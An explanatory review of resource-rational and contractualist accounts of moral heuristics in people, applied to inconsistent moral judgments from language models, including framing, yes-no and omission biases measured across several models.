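# Resource-rational explanations of inconsistent moral judgments in language models

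## What would it mean to explain an inconsistent moral judgment?

Many people ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for moral advice. The advice often changes when someone rewords a question, reorders the options or requests a different answer format, even though the situation stays the same. Moral inconsistency means giving incompatible moral judgments on cases that do not differ in any morally relevant way. People are morally inconsistent too, and cognitive scientists explain some human lapses as sensible responses to a hard problem, or as good use of limited time and attention. Such explanations may not carry over to language models.

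Suppose a person is on an important call when their roommate has a serious problem. They ask a language model whether to leave the call and help, and it answers "no". In a separate conversation, they ask whether to stay on the call rather than help, and it again answers "no". The person has to do one or the other, so nobody could follow both answers. The example comes from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, a news article about an experiment with four chatbot models in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025).

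### Chance, wording and reasons

A single pair of answers like this is weak evidence because it could have several quite different causes, including chance. Random inconsistency is disagreement between repeated answers to exactly the same question, and some models show a lot of it. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) put the trolley problem to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in 1,000 separate requests with identical wording. In this problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever, which diverts it to a track where it kills one. GPT-4o answered "yes" to pulling the lever 41.5% of the time and "no" 30.7% of the time, and most of the remaining replies avoided a clear verdict. At those rates, two runs picked at random would contradict each other about a quarter of the time.

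The amount of randomness depends on the question as well as the model. Pfeffer and colleagues ran the same test on o1-mini, which works through a problem in text before answering, and it answered "yes" to pulling the lever 99.2% of the time. They also asked both models about the footbridge dilemma, where the only way to save the five is to push a large man into the trolley's path. On this question, o1-mini was less consistent than GPT-4o. It answered "yes" in 40.1% of runs and "no" in 19.4%, and refused in about a third. GPT-4o never answered "yes" and answered "no" 89% of the time.

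A framing effect is a systematic change in judgment caused by a change in how the same case or question is worded. Because the effect is systematic, it remains after averaging over many runs, whereas random inconsistency averages out. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025), Oh and Demberg report that models' answers to moral questions were highly sensitive to edits as small as replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", a change that is irrelevant under any moral theory.

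Repeating the questions can distinguish a framing effect from chance. Let p be the probability that a model recommends helping the roommate, and suppose that the wording of the question does not affect p. The model then says "no" to leaving the meeting with probability 1 − p, and "no" to staying with probability p. Over two separate conversations, the probability of getting "no" both times is p(1 − p), which is at most one quarter. If researchers repeat the pair many times and get a double "no" in, say, 80% of the trials, chance alone cannot explain the result. A rate below one quarter is less informative, since a small framing effect could still be present.

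Some changes of judgment are principled rather than inconsistent. If the meeting has not started and the person can still send apologies, or if the roommate has already reached a doctor, a sensible adviser might give different advice because the relevant facts have changed. An adviser can also reconsider the same case, notice a consideration that the first answer left out, and withdraw that answer. In both kinds of change, the adviser has a reason that bears on the case and applies however the question is phrased. Somebody who thinks that walking out on colleagues is worse than making a roommate wait has a reason to say "no" to leaving and, for the same reason, should say "yes" to staying. It is hard to think of a reason that would support saying "no" to both.

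### How a language model produces an answer

The possible sources of these changes depend on how a model's answers are produced. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe this process in *Understanding Large Language Models*. Software first splits the question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, "unhappiness" might become "un", "h" and "appiness". The model uses the tokens so far to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The software then picks one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The calculation and the pick are repeated until the answer is complete.

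Random inconsistency comes from sampling. If "yes" has a probability of 58% and "no" has 42%, repeated draws will produce both. Setting the model to always choose the most probable token removes most of this randomness, but framing effects can remain because a different wording is a different input and can lead to different probabilities.

The probabilities come from training. Developers first adjust the model's weights, its billions of internal numerical settings, so that it gets better at predicting the next token in a very large collection of text, much of it from the internet. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably behave like an assistant. Post-training turns the base model into a chat assistant. Developers train it on examples of instructions with suitable responses, and use human raters' preferences among its outputs to make the preferred kinds more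 likely. Many recent models also learn to generate reasoning tokens, text in which the model works toward an answer before giving it. Reasoning tokens allow more computation per question. They also add another source of randomness, since two runs on the same question may follow different lines of reasoning and reach different answers.

This procedure doesn't check one answer against another. Unless the software feeds earlier conversations back in, the "no" about leaving doesn't affect the "no" about staying. Any consistency across wordings has to come from the weights the model learned in training, perhaps helped by reasoning tokens that restate differently worded questions in a common form.

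### Marr's three levels

One could follow every multiplication that led to the double "no" and still not understand why it happened. Keller and Eisenmann point out that language models in general keep surprising people even though their hardware and software are well understood. Cognitive scientists have long had a similar difficulty with brains. Many use a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who argued in 1982 that an information-processing system needs explaining at three levels. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply this scheme to language models in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*.

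**The computational level** concerns the problem that a system solves, or that its developers trained it to solve, and the ideal solution to that problem. Ku and colleagues give the example of a system trained to predict text, which should do better when the correct answer is common in text than when it is rare, even on tasks where frequency ought to be irrelevant. Researchers tested this by asking GPT-4, a model from 2023, to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29. Counting to 29 is no harder than counting to 30, but the number 30 presumably appears more often in writing. The analysis predicted this pattern of errors from the training objective, without examining the model's internals.

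**The algorithmic level** concerns the representations and procedures by which a system approximates the solution. Psychologists often infer these from errors, and the same method works on models. Models that accept images can easily spot an object that stands out from its surroundings. They do worse when they have to find an object by a combination of features, such as a red circle among red squares and blue circles, and worse still as the scene gets more crowded. They also sometimes attach one object's colour to another object's shape. Ku and colleagues read these errors as a sign that the models process many items at once using shared representations. For moral judgment, the corresponding question is which mechanism produces the judgment, such as applying a rule, weighing consequences or simulating an agreement.

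**The implementation level** concerns the physical parts that carry out the procedure, which in a language model are artificial neurons and their connections. In a technique called activation patching, researchers replace the activity at one place in the network, for instance with activity recorded from a different run, and see whether the output changes. This has helped identify "induction heads", components that let a model pick up a pattern from earlier in its input. Activation patching might also show which parts of the network push both answers in the roommate pair toward "no".

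Computational-level analysis looks especially promising for language models because developers write down the training objective, whereas the problems the human mind evolved to solve have to be inferred. But a chat assistant is trained on text prediction and then goes through post-training, so it is unclear which of these two problems its moral answers solve. Neither problem is the same as judging well, either. People write inconsistent things about morality, and a perfect predictor of their writing would reproduce the inconsistencies. A computational-level explanation of the double "no" could therefore be correct without justifying the answers. In human psychology, explaining a judgment tends to do more to justify it, because the theorist usually starts from a problem that the person has reason to solve.

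### Resource-rational analysis

An ideal solution may take more thinking than anyone can afford. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, build that limit into the definition of rationality. Resource-rational analysis explains behaviour as the best trade-off between the quality of a decision and the cost of the thinking it takes. Out of the set H of strategies that a mind is able to run, the resource-rational strategy is the one that maximises expected utility minus the expected cost of computation:

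best strategy = the h in H with the highest value of E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of running h]

Here u(result of h) is how good the resulting decision is, E is the average over the situations that might arise, and the cost is the time and mental resources the strategy uses, which could have gone to something else.

Suppose a quick rule gives the right answer 90% of the time and takes 1 unit of effort, while careful deliberation gives it 98% of the time and takes 10. If a right answer is worth V units of effort and a wrong one is worth nothing, the rule yields 0.90V − 1 and deliberation yields 0.98V − 10. Deliberation is better only when V is above 112.5. Below that, the resource-rational choice is the quick rule, even though it makes five times as many mistakes. People don't have to do this calculation themselves. Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, development and learning have already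 done most of the optimization, leaving people with simple strategies that suit their usual circumstances.

Anchoring is the best-known application. When people estimate a quantity, their estimates stay too close to whatever number they had in mind beforehand, even an irrelevant one. *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality* (Lieder, 2020) models the estimate as a series of small adjustments away from that starting number. Enough adjustments would remove its influence, but each one takes time, so it is often best to stop while the estimate is still biased. On this model, the bias should grow when taking time is penalized more heavily and shrink when errors are penalized more heavily. Two experiments found both effects.

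This departs from the older practice of counting every violation of logic or probability theory as an irrational error. Lieder and Griffiths suggest reserving the term "cognitive bias" for violations of resource rationality. They don't claim that every bias is optimal. Lieder reports that when people chose between gambles, their decision-making was at most 88% as resource-rational as it could have been. The theory also applies only where mistakes have had consequences often enough for evolution or experience to tune a strategy.

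Resource-rational explanations risk being unfalsifiable. Almost any behaviour is optimal under some set of computational limits, so a theorist who chooses the limits after seeing the behaviour can fit almost any result. Lieder and Griffiths allow the theorist to revise the assumed limits when predictions fail, but they describe this step as double-edged. They recommend measuring the limits independently where possible, and otherwise judging a model by how well it predicts phenomena it was not built to fit.

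We can at least measure how much computation a language model uses, and Ku and colleagues note that the resource-rational approach can address how many additional tokens a model should generate before answering. The roommate pair is still hard to explain this way, because the two questions are about equally long and a one-word answer to either takes about the same amount of computation. Anyone offering a resource-rational explanation has to say what the double "no" saves compared with a consistent pair of answers, and over what range of questions the habit behind it would be worthwhile.

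### Rules, consequences and agreements

Resource-rational analysis also needs a standard for the quality of a decision. The standard is simple for anchoring, where there is a true number to estimate. Moral philosophers disagree about the standard for moral judgments, and most of the theories that matter here belong to one of three families. Rule-based theories judge an act by whether it breaks a moral rule, such as a rule against killing or breaking promises. Consequentialist theories judge it by how good its outcomes are for everyone it affects. Contractualist theories permit an act if all relevantly affected parties could reasonably agree to it (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018, *The Cognitive Mechanisms of Contractualist Moral Decision-Making*).

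Psychologists use the same three ideas to describe how people think, and a single person may use all of them. In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues treat agreement as the ideal, and much everyday use of rules and welfare calculations as ways to approximate it with less effort. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) recommend a similar design for AI systems, but allow that other researchers may prefer a different ideal. A utilitarian ideal, which aims at the greatest overall well-being, might require extensive simulation to apply exactly, so it would also need shortcuts.

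The choice of ideal affects whether a shortcut counts as good, but it matters much less for recognising inconsistency. A rule about keeping commitments might favour staying in the meeting, and concern for the roommate's welfare might favour leaving, but doing neither would not be right under any plausible theory. Researchers can therefore establish that the two answers conflict without first settling which was wrong.

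Two questions remain about the roommate pair and the many cases like it. Do computational-level and resource-rational analyses fit what language models do, and do they fit better than rival explanations? Do these analyses help predict which questions will get inconsistent answers, and help correct those answers?

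## How do resource-rational models explain human moral heuristics?

Most people keep their promises and leave other people's property alone without working out each time whether doing so gives the best result. Resource-rational contractualism explains these habits as a way of saving effort. In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine and colleagues start from the idea, common in biology, economics and anthropology, that morality helps people with conflicting interests get along. Ideally, everyone affected by a decision would meet and negotiate. People can't do that every time someone wants to borrow a pen, so they need methods that take less effort.

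### What rational bargainers would agree to

Measuring how close a method comes to the ideal agreement requires a definition of that agreement. The theory usually uses the one from the mathematician John Nash, who proposed in 1950 that rational bargainers will choose the arrangement that maximises the product of their gains. Suppose Ann and Ben have ten tokens to divide, and each token is worth $1 to Ann and $2 to Ben. Giving Ben all ten produces the largest total, $20, but Ann gains nothing and has no reason to agree. The product of their gains is 0 × 20 = 0. With an even split, Ann gains $5 and Ben gains $10. The total is only $15, but the product is 50, the highest possible. Levine and colleagues think the even split is also closer to most people's idea of fairness.

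Nash measured each person's gain relative to what they would have if the talks failed. Suppose Ann and Ben can earn $100 together, while alone Ann could earn $40 and Ben nothing. The product of their gains is largest when Ann gets $70 and Ben gets $30, which leaves each $30 better off than without a deal. Ann gets more because she would earn more without a deal. This bargaining power creates a problem for the theory, which comes up later.

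### Cheaper substitutes for negotiation

A real negotiation requires the parties to talk, and it settles only the case at hand. People can talk less by simulating the negotiation in their heads or reusing the result of an earlier one. They can negotiate less often by settling something more general, such as a rule, and applying it to many cases. They can also combine the two approaches.

| What the agreement covers | Actual negotiation | Simulated negotiation | Stored result |
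|---|---|---|---|
| One particular case | Talking it over | Virtual bargaining | Following a precedent |
| How much each person's welfare counts | Negotiating the weights | Imagining whether others would accept the weight they are given | Maximising welfare with settled weights |
| A rule for many cases | Negotiating a rule | Universalization | Following the rule |

Virtual bargaining means judging an act by simulating what the affected people would agree to if they negotiated. Misyak and Chater (2014), in *Virtual bargaining*, proposed it as a theory of how people make decisions when the result depends on what others do. It also applies easily to moral questions. For example, a hungry employee who knows that a colleague keeps granola bars in her desk can consider whether she would let him take one if he could ask her.

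Universalization means considering what would happen if everybody did the same. The review *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (Le Pargneux, 2025) describes experiments about a new fishing hook that would empty a lake if enough people used it. Participants' judgments of a single fisherman depended on how many others wanted to use the hook, even though his own catch would do little damage.

Using settled welfare weights takes less work than imagining a negotiation. Parents who have already decided that their children count equally can divide a cake by thinking about who likes frosting, without imagining the children haggling. They still have to predict how each division would turn out. Following a rule doesn't require that prediction, so it takes the least effort of all. A rule against robbing one particular woman in one particular café on 7 May would never give the wrong answer, but it is too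 specific to be useful. A useful rule has to be fairly general, and a general rule will give the wrong answer in some cases.

Resource-rational contractualism differs from the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, which Le Pargneux also reviews. Greene attributes rule-based judgments to a fast, emotional process and consequentialist judgments to a slower, deliberate one that competes with it. In resource-rational contractualism, rules and welfare calculations are both estimates of the same agreement, and they conflict in the way two rough measurements of one distance can.

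### The formal version

The theory still has to specify when a person should use which method. Levine and colleagues give a formula for this in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*. They first define the mutual benefit of an arrangement x, which can be a single action or a set of rules:

B(x) = Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δu_N(x)

N is the number of people affected, and Δuᵢ(x) is the gain in utility of person i under x, compared with what that person would have without cooperation. B(x) is therefore Nash's product. An ideal agent would find the arrangement with the highest B. A limited agent chooses a mechanism and accepts the arrangement it leads to:

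best mechanism = the m in M with the highest value of E[B(x_m) − C(m, x_m)]

M is the set of mechanisms available to the agent, m is one of them, and x_m is the arrangement that m leads to. C(m, x_m) measures the resources needed to use m, including computation, rule storage and the effort of asking people what they want. E is an average over the agent's uncertainty about other people's utilities. The formula has the same form as Lieder and Griffiths's, but with mutual benefit in place of an individual's utility. A resource-intensive mechanism such as virtual bargaining is worth using when the information it provides about people's interests raises the expected mutual benefit by more than the mechanism raises C.

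Measuring one person's utility in different units doesn't change Nash's solution, because it multiplies every product by the same number. It can change the choice of mechanism, though, because the product changes while the cost does not. If everyone's gains double, the product becomes four times as large for two people and 1,024 times as large for ten. Whether bargaining is worth the effort therefore depends on the choice of scale, which needs its own justification. The product also makes sense only for arrangements in which everybody gains, since two losses multiplied together give a positive number. Levine and colleagues offer the formula as one formalization among several, and it seems safest to rely on its general form, benefit minus cost.

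### The switch point

An invented example applies the earlier comparison of a quick rule with careful deliberation to moral mechanisms. A rule finds the right arrangement 70% of the time and costs 1 unit of effort. Virtual bargaining finds it 95% of the time and costs 5. The right arrangement is worth S units and a wrong one is worth nothing, so S measures the stakes. The expected net benefits are:

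- rule: 0.70S − 1
- virtual bargaining: 0.95S − 5

Bargaining is better when 0.25S is greater than 4, which means when S is above 16. More generally, the switch point is the extra resources the more accurate mechanism uses, divided by its extra accuracy. With stakes of 10, the rule yields 6 and bargaining yields 4.5. With stakes of 40, the rule yields 27 and bargaining yields 33.

Suppose that a man with this policy considers entering his neighbour's garden while the neighbour is away. In one case, he would fetch his ball and water drooping plants. In the other, he would shut off a burst pipe that is flooding both houses. The neighbour would have agreed to either. If the ball case is worth 10 units and the pipe case 40, the man will apply the rule about private property in the ball case and judge that going in would be wrong, but he will think harder about the pipe and judge that going in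 is fine.

These judgments are inconsistent by the contractualist standard, because that standard depends on the neighbour's agreement, and he would have agreed both times. But they come from a single policy, and on average the man would do worse if he always followed the rule or always bargained. A resource-rational explanation of an inconsistency identifies a policy that is good overall and shows that the conflicting judgments are among its drawbacks.

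The explanation also makes testable predictions. Mistakes should be more common when little is at stake. Two cases with the same stakes, difficulty and relevant rules should get the same judgment. The formula doesn't include wording, so rewording a question should matter only if it changes how much seems to be at stake, how hard the case is to think through, or which stored rule comes to mind. Besides high stakes, Levine and colleagues expect people to make more effort in unusual situations, because old agreements fit them badly, and when their own interests are involved. For example, if two colleagues want the same empty office, the one who would lose under a seniority rule has more reason to reconsider who should get it.

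### Evidence that people judge by agreement

Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *When rules are over-ruled*, tested whether people use virtual bargaining to decide when to break a rule. They wrote strange cases so that participants would not have an answer ready. In them, a wealthy stranger offers a man called Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property, such as painting the front door blue.

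The first experiment had 360 participants. Each saw either one offer of between $100 and $1 million or a version in which the stranger threatens to kill Hank's son. They then judged ten kinds of damage, from painting the mailbox to demolishing the house. Another 100 people estimated how much money Hank would want in exchange for allowing the same damage to his own property.

Approval rose with the size of the offer and fell with the amount of compensation that people would demand for the damage. If people simply applied a rule against interfering with property, neither the offer nor the damage should affect their answers. On a softer version of the rule, only the damage should matter. However, 59.7% of participants did fit the strict rule, rejecting every case they saw. Both effects remained among the other 123 participants.

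These effects alone don't establish bargaining, because someone who wants to maximise total welfare, or who cares about the neighbour but less than about Hank, would also approve more readily when the offer is large and the damage small. The researchers therefore asked how much of the money Hank owed his neighbour. Many participants said half. Others gave answers that tracked the compensation the damage would call for, as long as the offer could cover it. When it couldn't, people often said he owed the whole sum. A neighbour might plausibly accept any of these deals. But a welfare maximiser has little reason to match the payment to the damage, and someone with partial concern for the neighbour has no particular reason to choose an even split.

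A mixture of these two motives could still produce both patterns. To rule this out, a second experiment with 163 participants added other possible recipients for the money. The stranger offers Hank $1 million to paint the house of Steve, a man Hank has never met. Hank has also read about Carol, whose house was repainted by mistake. Participants motivated by total welfare should want the money to go to charity, while those motivated by sympathy for people with repainted houses should treat Steve and Carol alike. Only 1.8% chose charity and nobody chose to pay Carol alone, while 42.3% said that Hank should accept and pay only Steve, whose agreement he needs. Another 41.7% said that Hank should refuse, so strict rule-following again accounted for a large share of the answers.

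In a third experiment, the researchers kept the paint and the million dollars the same and varied only whether the neighbour was described as reasonable and likely to agree or as unreasonable and likely to refuse. A first run with 145 participants was inconclusive. In a second run with 582, people were clearly more likely to favour taking the money and sharing it when the neighbour was reasonable.

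Similar results have appeared with real incentives. Le Pargneux reports a lottery game in which players could destroy someone else's ticket without permission, which released extra tickets. Most thought it was morally best to destroy the ticket and share the extra ones with its owner, rather than leave the ticket alone, keep the extra tickets, or give them to a third player for whom they were worth more.

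It is less clear whether people in these experiments simulate a negotiation. Le Pargneux distinguishes "fully-fledged" virtual bargaining, in which a person imagines offers and counter-offers, from a "minimal" kind, in which a person thinks directly of an arrangement that would suit everyone, such as a 50–50 split. He finds evidence for the minimal kind and leaves open whether people also do the fully-fledged kind. The difference matters because the resource-rational part of the theory assumes that bargaining takes a lot of effort. If "offer him half" comes to mind almost as quickly as "leave his property alone", following the rule saves little effort, and something else must explain why so many people stick to it.

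### Evidence that people switch when the stakes rise

Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the trade-off in *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*. They used the same kind of case, which people could judge either by virtual bargaining or by a standard rule, and varied the stakes. They fitted a probabilistic model to the judgments to find which policy best described each participant. About a third followed the rule when the stakes were low and bargained when they were high, about a third always followed the rule, and about a third always bargained. A model with the opposite policy, in which people put in more effort when the stakes were lower, did not fit the data.

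This directly supports the theory, but the evidence comes from only a third of the participants. A defender could say that the others' switch points lie outside the range the experiment covered. In the invented example above, raising the cost of bargaining from 5 to 41 moves the switch point from 16 to 160, and lowering it to 2 moves the switch point to 4. In an experiment with stakes between 10 and 100, a person with a cost of 41 would always follow the rule and a person with a cost of 2 would always bargain, although both would be making the same trade-off.

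That may be right, but it raises the earlier worry that the limits are chosen to fit the behaviour. To test it, researchers would have to measure how hard each participant finds bargaining, for instance from response times on unrelated problems, and use this to predict who will switch and where. Testing a wider range of stakes would also help. The painted-door experiment hints that it would, since approval rarely passed 50% for any sum of money but most participants accepted the damage when Hank's son's life depended on it.

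Kardos takes the doubt further in a commentary on the theory, *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism*. He argues that computational capacity alone does not determine which moral process people use, citing evidence that rule-like judgments persist and that people prefer some kinds of judgment to others. The participants who never switched fit his view at least as well as they fit the theory. Some of them may believe, however much time they have to think, that nobody should touch another person's property without asking.

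### Omission bias and stored action values

People can state the rule in the painted-door cases, but other heuristics are harder to put into words. One is omission bias, the preference for harm from doing nothing over equal or smaller harm from acting. Resource-rational models can explain this bias with an idea from reinforcement learning, the study of how animals and machines learn from reward. A model-based method predicts the consequences of each option and compares them. A model-free method looks up a stored value for the type of action, based on how such actions turned out before. Looking up a value takes much less computation. Levine and colleagues treat rules, habits and customs as such stored values.

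In another invented example, a person has pushed people ten times. Eight of those pushes had outcomes worth −10 each and two made no difference, so her stored value for pushing is the average, −8. She has also done nothing many times, and about one in a hundred of those times ended equally badly, so her stored value for doing nothing is −0.1. If she now has to push someone to prevent a worse harm, her stored values favour doing nothing however bad that harm would be, because she hasn't compared the outcomes in this case. The two values differ so much because pushing is a narrow category with mostly bad outcomes, while doing nothing covers most of life and rarely ends badly.

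These values are usually good guides, since most pushes are a bad idea, but they mislead in rare cases where a normally harmful act prevents something worse. The account therefore predicts that omission bias depends on a person's history. Surgeons, for example, have often cut people open with good results, so they should be less reluctant than others to cause harm by cutting. It also predicts that the bias will shrink when the stakes are high and people have plenty of time to think, because comparing the consequences is then worth the effort. If the bias stays just as strong under those conditions, learned values may still cause it, but relying on them is no longer a good use of limited resources.

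Stored values can also make moral judgments depend on wording, because a person has to classify an action before looking up its value, and a description can affect the classification. "Switching off the ventilator" and "letting the patient die" may describe the same event but call up different values. Omission bias alone would not produce the double "no" in the roommate example, though. Someone biased toward inaction should say "no" to leaving the call and "yes" to staying on it, and those answers are consistent.

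People also need a way to tell when a rule is about to fail, and it has to take little effort. Levine and colleagues point out that a person who checked every rule against a simulated negotiation would save no effort by using rules. Cognitive scientists have no general solution to this "strategy selection problem", but learning could provide part of one. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) found that people learn from the outcomes of their decisions which strategy to trust. Someone who learns this way can come to divide decisions sensibly between rules and harder thinking without ever calculating when to switch. How well this works depends on the feedback, however, and a person who rarely sees the harm a rule does has little chance to learn that it fails.

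### Is agreement the right ideal?

All of these explanations use the bargained agreement as the standard for a good judgment. Many earlier researchers also regarded moral rules as heuristics that save mental effort, but thought they approximate whatever maximizes total welfare. Levine and colleagues reply that actual rules look more like the products of bargaining. For example, a promise binds until both parties agree to drop it, even if breaking it would help one of them slightly more than it would hurt the other. A utilitarian can answer that reliable promises and secure property raise total welfare in the long run, so these rules don't show which view is right. The experiment with Steve and Carol is better evidence, because hardly anyone wanted to send the money where it would do the most good.

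If moral judgments follow what rational people would agree to, they should favour the person with more bargaining power, meaning the one who can more easily walk away. Le Pargneux and Cushman tested this in *Moral Judgment Is Sensitive to Bargaining Power*, using 12 scenarios in which one of two people had to do something unpleasant for both to benefit, such as two colleagues deciding who gets dropped off first from a shared taxi. Across five experiments, participants' judgments of what it was appropriate to ask or refuse favoured the person with more bargaining power.

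This supports contractualism as a description of moral judgment, but it is uncomfortable as a justification. A worker with no alternatives may rationally accept terrible pay, and many people think something is wrong with that arrangement even though both sides gain from it. Levine and colleagues accept that their theory has trouble with such cases. Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman offer one way to reconcile the findings. In *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions*, they suggest that moral judgments depend on whether the logic of bargaining drives the interaction. If so, agreement is the standard for some moral problems, and equality may be a better one for others.

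The theory does not cover some moral judgments. People condemn acts that have no victim, such as consensual incest, and they feel strong duties to their infant children, who have no bargaining power. Levine and colleagues exclude victimless acts from the theory, and they think natural selection explains duties to infants better than agreement does.

Resource-rational models can also assume self-interest instead of a contractualist ideal. *A Resource-Rational Process Model of Fairness in the Ultimatum Game* does this for a game in which one player proposes how to split some money, and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. People often reject low offers, which looks like a sacrifice for the sake of fairness. The model reproduces these rejections with players who maximise only their own expected utility but judge each offer against what they had expected to receive.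 So when a resource-rational model fits people's behaviour well, that is only weak evidence for the ideal it assumes.

Other commentaries concern the list of mechanisms. Radkani and Saxe, in *Delegation to legitimate authority as a resource rational mechanism*, point out that people often leave the bargaining to legitimate representatives. Someone who accepts a tax rate because an elected parliament set it has neither negotiated nor simulated anything. Delegation can be added to the formula as another member of M, one that takes little effort and whose accuracy depends on the representative. Adding mechanisms this easily makes the theory harder to falsify, just as adjusting the limits does.

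In *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, Mullen and Bauman raise a problem about the accuracy of virtual bargaining. Research on negotiation shows that people are egocentric and have limited ability to simulate negotiations in their heads. In the invented example, virtual bargaining was right 95% of the time. If self-serving guesses about what others would accept reduced this to 75%, the switch point would rise from 16 to 80. At 70% or below, keeping to the rule would be the resource-rational choice at any stakes. Strict rule-followers may have a point if they distrust their ability to judge what a neighbour would put up with.

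### Threshold deontology

Threshold deontology, a much older idea in moral philosophy, also predicts that people will break rules when the stakes are high. It holds that a moral rule binds even when breaking it would do somewhat more good, but stops binding once the good at stake is large enough. A person with this view would refuse to damage a neighbour's door for $100 but would do it to save a child's life. The threshold is part of the person's moral view and doesn't depend on the effort of thinking, so someone with unlimited time would have the same one.

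The painted-door experiments give some reason to prefer virtual bargaining to a simple threshold view. Participants were more willing to accept the deal when the neighbour was reasonable, but the neighbour's temperament plays no part in a simple threshold view. Such a view also does not explain why Hank should pay Steve rather than Carol. However, these results concern agreement, which a threshold deontologist could take into account without accepting any claim about the effort of thinking. The switching that Trujillo and colleagues found is more ambiguous. People who drop the rule at high stakes and start to consider the neighbour's interests may be thinking harder because the stakes now justify the effort, or they may believe that the rule no longer applies.

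High-stakes dilemmas don't easily separate the two views. In the footbridge dilemma, many people refuse to push the man even though five lives are at stake. This is compatible with the resource-rational prediction, which is about how much effort people put into the judgment. Someone who carefully simulates a negotiation may conclude that the man would never agree, and so reach the same verdict as the rule. A threshold deontologist can explain the refusal by saying that five lives are below the threshold.

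A better test would hold the stakes fixed and vary how much effort thinking takes. On the resource-rational account, time pressure should make people keep to the rule at higher stakes than usual, and help with the reasoning should make them break it at lower stakes. If people instead had a fixed moral threshold, there would be no reason to expect either change. Levine and colleagues similarly predict that encouraging virtual bargaining in people who would not otherwise have used it will lead more of them to judge that breaking the rule is permissible.

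The two views also differ on whether the pattern needs correcting. According to threshold deontology, a person who refuses at low stakes and agrees at high stakes may be right both times. On the resource-rational account, the low-stakes refusal can be a mistake that would have taken too much effort to avoid, and such mistakes should become less common when thinking takes less effort.

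## How much do language models' moral judgments change when a question is reworded?

Researchers have reworded moral questions for language models by swapping "Do you leave?" for "Do you stay?", inserting a "not", and relabelling the options. Under the resource-rational account, these changes should make no difference, because the stakes, the difficulty and the relevant rules seem to stay the same. Some models gave very different answers after the rewording, and others hardly changed theirs. The measured size of the effect also depends on how the researchers counted a change of judgment.

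### Doing nothing and saying "no"

A model's answer of "no" to pulling the trolley lever could reflect an objection to killing one person to save five, a preference for doing nothing in most situations, or just a tendency to answer "no". Cheung and colleagues ran three studies that help separate these explanations. They tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5, all current in 2024, and prompted the models either to give advice or to answer as a research participant would.

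Study 1 compared the models with 285 people on 22 dilemmas. Some dilemmas set a person's own interests against the greater good, and others set a moral rule against a better overall outcome. When a rule conflicted with a better outcome, the models favoured inaction even more than people did. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports that the models favoured inaction whether or not acting would have broken a rule, which suggests they weren't only following rules. The footbridge dilemma and many like it can't separate the two explanations, because doing nothing also obeys the rule against killing.

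This preference can make a model look altruistic. 404 Media gives the example of someone who hates their job but helps a lot of people by doing it. In dilemmas about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required doing nothing. A researcher who asked only about staying in the job would conclude that the models are far more altruistic than people.

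Study 2 had 474 human participants. The researchers reworded the questions so that "yes" and "no" traded places while the options stayed the same. In the roommate example, let y₁ be the share of runs in which a model says "yes" to leaving the call, and y₂ the share in which it says "yes" to staying. The person has to do one or the other, so a consistent model has y₁ + y₂ = 1. A simple measure of yes-no bias is the departure from that sum:

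yes-no bias = y₁ + y₂ − 1

Suppose y₁ is 0.3 and y₂ is 0.5. The bias is −0.2, so "no" is 20 percentage points more common than "yes" across the two questions. The model recommends leaving in 30% of runs when asked whether to leave and in 50% when asked whether to stay. The average, 40%, is a fairer estimate of its stance, because the bias toward "no" works against leaving in the first question and against staying in the second.

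People's answers stayed relatively stable in Study 2, according to PsyPost, but most of the models leaned toward "no". GPT-4o was an exception, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*.

Study 3 repeated the comparison with 491 people and with everyday dilemmas adapted from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. 404 Media reports an average gap between "yes" and "no" of 4.6 percentage points in people and 9.8 to 33.7 points in the four models. According to 404 Media, the questions asked whether someone was in the wrong for doing something, or for not doing it. Answering "no" to both can be coherent, since either choice may be acceptable. But people showed a much smaller gap on the same questions, and this problem doesn't affect Study 2, because its rewordings were logically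 equivalent.

Cheung and colleagues traced the biases to post-training in a fourth study. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) divides the yes-no bias into stance, position, word and verdict components.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) have since found omission bias in a larger set of dilemmas. *OMIT the Action* uses 218 pairs of dilemmas in which doing nothing has opposite results. In one pair, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend waits for the driver's instruction, and the question is whether to tell the friend to go ahead. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether to stop them. Answering "no" both times leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets it die quickly in the second.

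| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

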